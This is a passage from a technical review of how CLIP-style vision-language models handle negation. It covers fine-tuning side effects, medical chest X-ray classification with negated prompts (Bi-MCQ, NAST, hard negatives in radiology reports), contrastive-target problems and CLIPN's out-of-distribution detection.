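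For a margin of 0.1, this limit is 3.4 at a temperature of 0.07 but only 0.0045 at 0.01. At 0.07, training keeps changing the similarities of pairs the model already separates well, while at 0.01 it barely changes them and concentrates on the few difficult pairs. Batch size had a smaller effect than temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, going from 128 to 2,048 pairs per batch added about 1 point, while using a temperature of 0.07 instead subtracted almost 4.

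It is hard to tell whether temperature was a problem for SemCLIP, because its temperature is learnable and the paper does not give the starting value. If training started from the checkpoint's value, the temperature was probably already low. Wang and colleagues also trained for only one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so their experiments do not show that a good temperature would prevent forgetting over 200 epochs at 50 times that rate.

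Training only the text encoder does not by itself cause such losses. CoN-CLIP and ParaCLIP both froze the image encoder and scored close to CLIP or slightly above it on ImageNet. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* also trained only the text encoder and reports a minimal loss in classification. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that text encoders are less prone to overfitting than image encoders, because contrastive training made their models better at finding images for a caption but worse at finding captions for an image. SemCLIP's long training at a high learning rate is therefore a more plausible cause than its choice of encoder.

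The version of SemCLIP trained on CC-Neg classifies less accurately on every dataset than the version trained on SugarCrepe++, although CC-Neg has 48 times as many examples. A shortage of different captions therefore cannot explain the difference. Because the number of epochs is fixed at 200, the larger dataset also means more training. CC-Neg's roughly 205,000 training examples are shown to the model 41 million times in total, compared with fewer than one million for SugarCrepe++. The longer training may have moved the class prompts further from their original positions.

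The source of the captions may also contribute to the gap. The images and captions in CC-Neg come from CC3M, and those in SugarCrepe++ come from COCO. When Oh and colleagues retrained NegCLIP on 100,000 examples from each source, the version trained on CC3M scored 2.5 points lower on classification. The two versions of SemCLIP differ by 6.9 points on average over the five datasets, so the source alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

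None of this shows how much of the loss comes from the paraphrase and negation terms. The fine-tuned baseline was trained for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate, and may have forgotten just as much. The new terms could have made the forgetting worse, as they did for caption matching on SugarCrepe++, or reduced it.

### A test that needs no new training

Ngan and colleagues posted their preprint on 20 November 2025, and no revised version or independent replication appears to have followed. The most useful missing comparison would take little compute, because all the models share one image encoder. A researcher with the trained weights could embed the test images once, then embed the class prompts with the starting checkpoint, the fine-tuned baseline and SemCLIP with two directions, using the same templates for all three. The difference in accuracy between the checkpoint and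 the baseline would show how much fine-tuning weakened ordinary classification, and the difference between the baseline and SemCLIP would show whether the new losses helped or harmed it.

The frozen image encoder also lets users avoid the loss in classification accuracy. They can embed ordinary class prompts with the original checkpoint's text encoder and use SemCLIP's only for searches that contain a negation, because both text encoders work with the same stored image embeddings.

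## Classification tasks whose labels contain a negation

Some classification tasks use class prompts that contain a negation. A medical model can detect pneumonia by comparing an X-ray with the prompts "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and a model can use prompts such as "a photo without a dog" to detect that an object belongs to none of its classes. Understanding negation should help directly with both tasks, but a model can also do well on them without understanding it.

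### Diagnosis with a pair of prompts

An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so picking the single best match from a list of diseases does not work. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, introduced CheXzero, which tests for each disease separately. They started from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP and trained it further on 377,110 chest X-rays with their radiology reports. If $s_+$ and $s_-$ are an image's similarities to "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the probability of pneumonia is

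$$p = \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_-/\tau}}$$

The usual measure for such tests is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. CheXzero averaged 0.889 over five conditions on 500 test images. Its yes-or-no diagnoses were about as good as those of three radiologists, with no statistically significant difference on average. Tiu and colleagues did use a labelled validation set to choose the best versions of the model and the probability above which it reports a disease.

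### How a model can ignore "no" and still do well

The probability depends only on the difference $s_+ - s_-$, and the AUC only on how that difference ranks the images. The negated prompt can therefore be wrong about every image without spoiling the result. In this example with invented similarities and $\tau$ = 0.01, adding "no" merely weakens the match with pneumonia:

| X-ray | "pneumonia" | "no pneumonia" | Difference | Probability of pneumonia |
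|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 98% |
| Healthy | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 73% |

"No pneumonia" wrongly fits the sick patient's X-ray better than the healthy patient's. The difference between the scores for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" still ranks the two patients correctly, and a cut-off of 90% would give the right diagnosis for both. The method would fail if the two prompts had identical embeddings, because the difference would always be zero, but the embeddings only need to differ in a way that helps separate sick patients from healthy ones. The word "no" could also move a prompt's embedding closer to those of healthy X-rays in general, whichever disease the prompt names.

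Published results show this pattern. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bi-MCQ*, tested three medical models on ChestXray14, a set of X-rays with labels for 14 diseases, using the prompts "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". For the negated prompt, a high AUC means that images without the disease score higher:

| Model | Positive prompt alone | Negated prompt alone | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
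| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.773 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.602 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.562 |

All three models do worse than guessing when given only the negated prompt. KAD nearly ignores the word "no". Treating its score for "There is no [disease]" as evidence that the disease is present would give an AUC of 0.758, almost as good as with the positive prompt. CARZero still reaches 0.773 when it uses both prompts together, even though its negated prompt alone does worse than guessing.

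Adding the negated prompt usually hurts performance. Kim and Lee tested the three models on four datasets, and using both prompts beat using the positive prompt alone in only 2 of the 12 cases, by less than 0.02 each time. A good AUC from a pair of prompts, such as CheXzero's, is therefore not evidence that a model understands negation.

### Do medical models understand "no"?

NegBench includes a more direct test, using chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. In the control task, the model chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung). In the negation task, the second option is "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Alhamoud and colleagues report that performance fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH from the control task to the negation task.

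BioMedCLIP was trained on images and captions from scientific papers. CONCH is a model for pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Chest X-rays are outside its field, so its larger drop is weak evidence of how it handles negation on tissue slides. The control task is also easier for a model that only matches nouns, because the two options name different conditions. NegBench's fine-tuning experiments used general web images, so they do not show whether similar training would help medical models.

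Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, made a cleaner comparison by asking the same question with and without a negation. Medicine often has a positive phrase for the absence of a disease, such as "normal heart size" for "no cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). With two radiologists, they compiled a list of such phrases and wrote pairs of multiple-choice questions about 6,965 X-ray studies. All seven medical models they tested did worse on the negated version. This suggests that replacing a negated prompt with a positive description of a healthy finding would help with some diagnoses.

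A shortage of negated training text cannot fully explain these failures. One of the seven models, BioViL-T, was trained on radiology reports, where negation is routine. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025) found that the most common report in MIMIC, a large public collection of X-rays and reports, was "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which appeared 15,829 times. Models that answer in text have a related problem. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) reports that several strong medical models choose "no pneumothorax" for an X-ray that shows one, and that asking them to reason step by step does not reliably prevent this.

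### Bi-MCQ: fine-tuning with multiple-choice questions

Kim and Lee argue that ordinary contrastive fine-tuning teaches medical models little about absence. Most patients lack most diseases, so a prompt like "no evidence of disease" fits many images and is too easy to match. Their method, Bi-MCQ, makes positive and negated statements compete in two kinds of question:

- **Image to text.** The model sees an X-ray and picks the one true statement from positive, negated and mixed candidates. For a patient with pneumonia and no fluid around the lungs, "There is pneumonia but no effusion" could compete with "There is effusion but no pneumonia".
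- **Text to image.** The model sees a statement and picks the one image in the batch that fits it.

The loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for the two kinds of question. One cross-attention module compares the embedding of the whole image with the parts of the statement, and another compares the embedding of the whole statement with the parts of the image. In each direction, a small network turns the result into a score, which is used instead of a cosine similarity.

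Training used only the disease labels of ChestXray14. Open-I, CheXpert and PadChest come from other sources and test whether the gains carry over. The AUCs for CARZero, before and after fine-tuning, were:

| Dataset | Positive prompt | Negated prompt | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestXray14 | 0.811 → 0.851 | 0.429 → 0.836 | 0.773 → 0.849 |
| Open-I | 0.861 → 0.858 | 0.393 → 0.859 | 0.842 → 0.859 |
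| CheXpert | 0.923 → 0.896 | 0.491 → 0.896 | 0.903 → 0.898 |
| PadChest | 0.799 → 0.833 | 0.393 → 0.811 | 0.810 → 0.825 |

The negated prompt went from worse than guessing to nearly as good as the positive one on every dataset, but the positive prompt did not improve consistently. It improved on ChestXray14, but the model had trained on labels for the same diseases there, so this is no longer a zero-shot result. On the other three datasets, it improved once and got worse twice. With KAD and MedKLIP included, the positive prompt improved in four of the nine tests on those three datasets and got worse in five, while the negated prompt improved in eight.

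Even the improvement on ChestXray14 may not depend on negation. Kim and Lee also fine-tuned CARZero on the same data with a contrastive loss and positive prompts only. This consistently improved results with positive prompts but worsened results with negated prompts.

Most of the gain on negation remained when both encoders were frozen and only the modules that compare images with text were trained. The AUC for negated prompts on ChestXray14 still reached 0.781, a gain equal to 86% of the full improvement. As in the steering experiments by Sammani and colleagues, the text encoder already held usable information about "no", but the original scoring method used it poorly.

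In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) applied CoN-CLIP's losses to chest X-rays in a much smaller study, with 230 training images and 70 test images, all for a single condition. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning improved retrieval with negated and composite prompts by about 10%, and CoN-CLIP's losses improved it by nearly 15%. Both made results with positive prompts slightly worse. Ordinary fine-tuning again produced most of the gain, though the test is too small to be conclusive.

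### Negated reports in pretraining

Ko and Park provide the best evidence from medicine that training with negations can improve classification. They trained several models on the same MIMIC reports, with and without hard negatives. They made each hard negative by using a language model to remove everything about one of the patient's findings from a report, then using a program to insert a statement that the finding was absent.

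Some of the models also used soft labels, which give partial credit to reports with similar wording or the same findings instead of counting all other reports in the batch as wrong. Another variant added graphs of the medical terms in each report and the relations between them.

The table shows how often each model preferred the true MIMIC report to one with a false negation, and how often it preferred the true report to one that merely left a finding out. The last column averages six zero-shot classification tests, three scored by AUC and three by accuracy:

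| Training | True report over false negation | True report over incomplete one | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| With hard negatives | 97.3 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| With soft labels | – | – | 72.9 |
| With soft labels and hard negatives | – | – | 74.4 |
| With soft labels and graphs | – | – | 73.5 |
| With soft labels, graphs and hard negatives | 96.5 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

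Hard negatives alone raised the first score by 22 points and the classification score by less than one. Ko and Park suspect that the model learned to spot unnatural negations, which would explain why it got no better at rejecting incomplete reports.

With soft labels, adding hard negatives raised classification scores by 1.5 points without graphs and 1.7 points with them. Scores improved on all six tests in both comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The studies of general images rarely show such gains over matched baselines.

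Training on negation may not explain all of the improvement, however. For healthy patients, the hard negative was a real report with a single abnormal finding, so the model was also trained to tell healthy X-rays from mildly abnormal ones. The tests are also closer to negation than ImageNet is. Detecting pneumonia means separating presence from absence, whereas classifying an ImageNet image means choosing among 1,000 names, so a gain on the first task does not imply a gain on the second. Reporting results for positive prompts alone, as in the Bi-MCQ study, would show whether the improvement extends beyond prompts for absence.

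### When the loss punishes true negations

Soft labels helped more than hard negatives. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* why the ordinary loss works badly here. A statement like "no pleural effusion" is true of many X-rays, but under this loss it counts as a match only for the patient whose report it came from.

Suppose a batch has 128 X-rays, each paired with a sentence saying whether there is an effusion, and 77 of the patients have none. For each of those 77 patients' X-rays, 77 sentences are true, so a model that interprets the sentences perfectly can only divide its probability equally among them. This gives a loss of $\log 77 = 4.34$, compared with $\log 128 = 4.85$ for uniform probability over all 128 sentences. To get below 4.34, the model must match each image to its own sentence among the true ones,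 using clues such as the radiologist's phrasing or a marker at the edge of the picture.

Gao and colleagues saw the effects when they trained on MIMIC. With batches of 128, zero-shot accuracy at finding diseases rose and then fell while the loss kept improving. The model's accuracy at locating an enlarged heart also dropped, from a peak of 39.4% to 21.3% at the end of training. With batches of 1,024, the model learned almost nothing. Both problems also appeared with synthetic pictures of simple shapes whose captions overlapped in the same way, so medical language is not the cause.

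The proposed remedy, CorLIP, counts a text as a match whenever its claims agree with the image. This largely removed the late decline and kept training stable with batches of up to 2,048. The problem is much smaller for general CLIP models because ordinary web captions are more specific. But it could grow if researchers added many short negated captions, since "no cat" is true of most photographs.

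### CLIPN: rejecting images of unknown classes

A zero-shot classifier normally has to choose a class from its list, even if none of them fits the image. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising such images. For this task, *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a second text encoder to CLIP for prompts that contain a negation. The new encoder starts as a copy of the original and is trained on CC3M captions, while the original text encoder and the image encoder stay frozen. In the best version, 16 learned vectors replace negating phrases like "a photo without".

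Let $s_j$ be an image's similarity to the ordinary prompt for class $j$, and $s_j^{\text{no}}$ its similarity to the "no" prompt. The probability that the image does not show class $j$ is

$$p_j^{\text{no}} = \frac{e^{s_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}{e^{s_j/\tau}+e^{s_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}$$

One training loss lowers this probability for an image's own caption and raises it for the captions of other images. Another pushes the ordinary and "no" embeddings of each caption apart. At test time, CLIPN combines $p_j^{\text{no}}$ with CLIP's usual class probabilities $p_j$ to get the probability of an unknown class:

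$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - \sum_j (1-p_j^{\text{no}})\,p_j$$

CLIPN rejects the image if $p_{\text{unknown}}$ exceeds every $p_j$. Suppose the classes are cow, cat and fish, and the picture shows a dog. With invented numbers, CLIP might give the three classes 20%, 70% and 10%, and the "no" probabilities might be 90%, 80% and 95%. The sum is then $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.165$, so $p_{\text{unknown}}$ is 83.5% and CLIPN rejects the picture instead of calling it a cat.

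The ViT-B/16 version of CLIPN averaged an AUC of 93.1% at separating images of ImageNet's classes from four sets of unfamiliar images. The best earlier method, MCM, which uses only the ordinary class prompts, averaged 90.8%. When the cut-off was set to accept 95% of the ImageNet images, CLIPN wrongly accepted 31.1% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 42.7% for MCM. Wang and colleagues took MCM's figures from its own paper, so a different starting checkpoint could account for part of the gap. The best baseline they ran themselves reached an AUC of 88.8%.

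The method's performance depends on how it uses the "no" prompts as well as on having them. A simpler rule that checks only the top class's "no" prompt scored 86.4%, below MCM. The full method averaged 91.5% with handwritten negations in place of the learned vectors, so part of its success comes from the learned vectors, which need not correspond to any English word for "no".

Later research turned mainly to few-shot methods, which typically learn from 1 to 16 labelled images of each known class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) reports that CLIPN, which uses no such images, performs about as well as some of these methods.

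None of this measures accuracy among the known classes. CLIPN keeps CLIP's original encoders for the ordinary prompts, so when it accepts an image, it gives the same answer CLIP would give with those prompts. It therefore can't classify more of these images correctly than CLIP does, and it classifies fewer correctly if it rejects any that CLIP got right.
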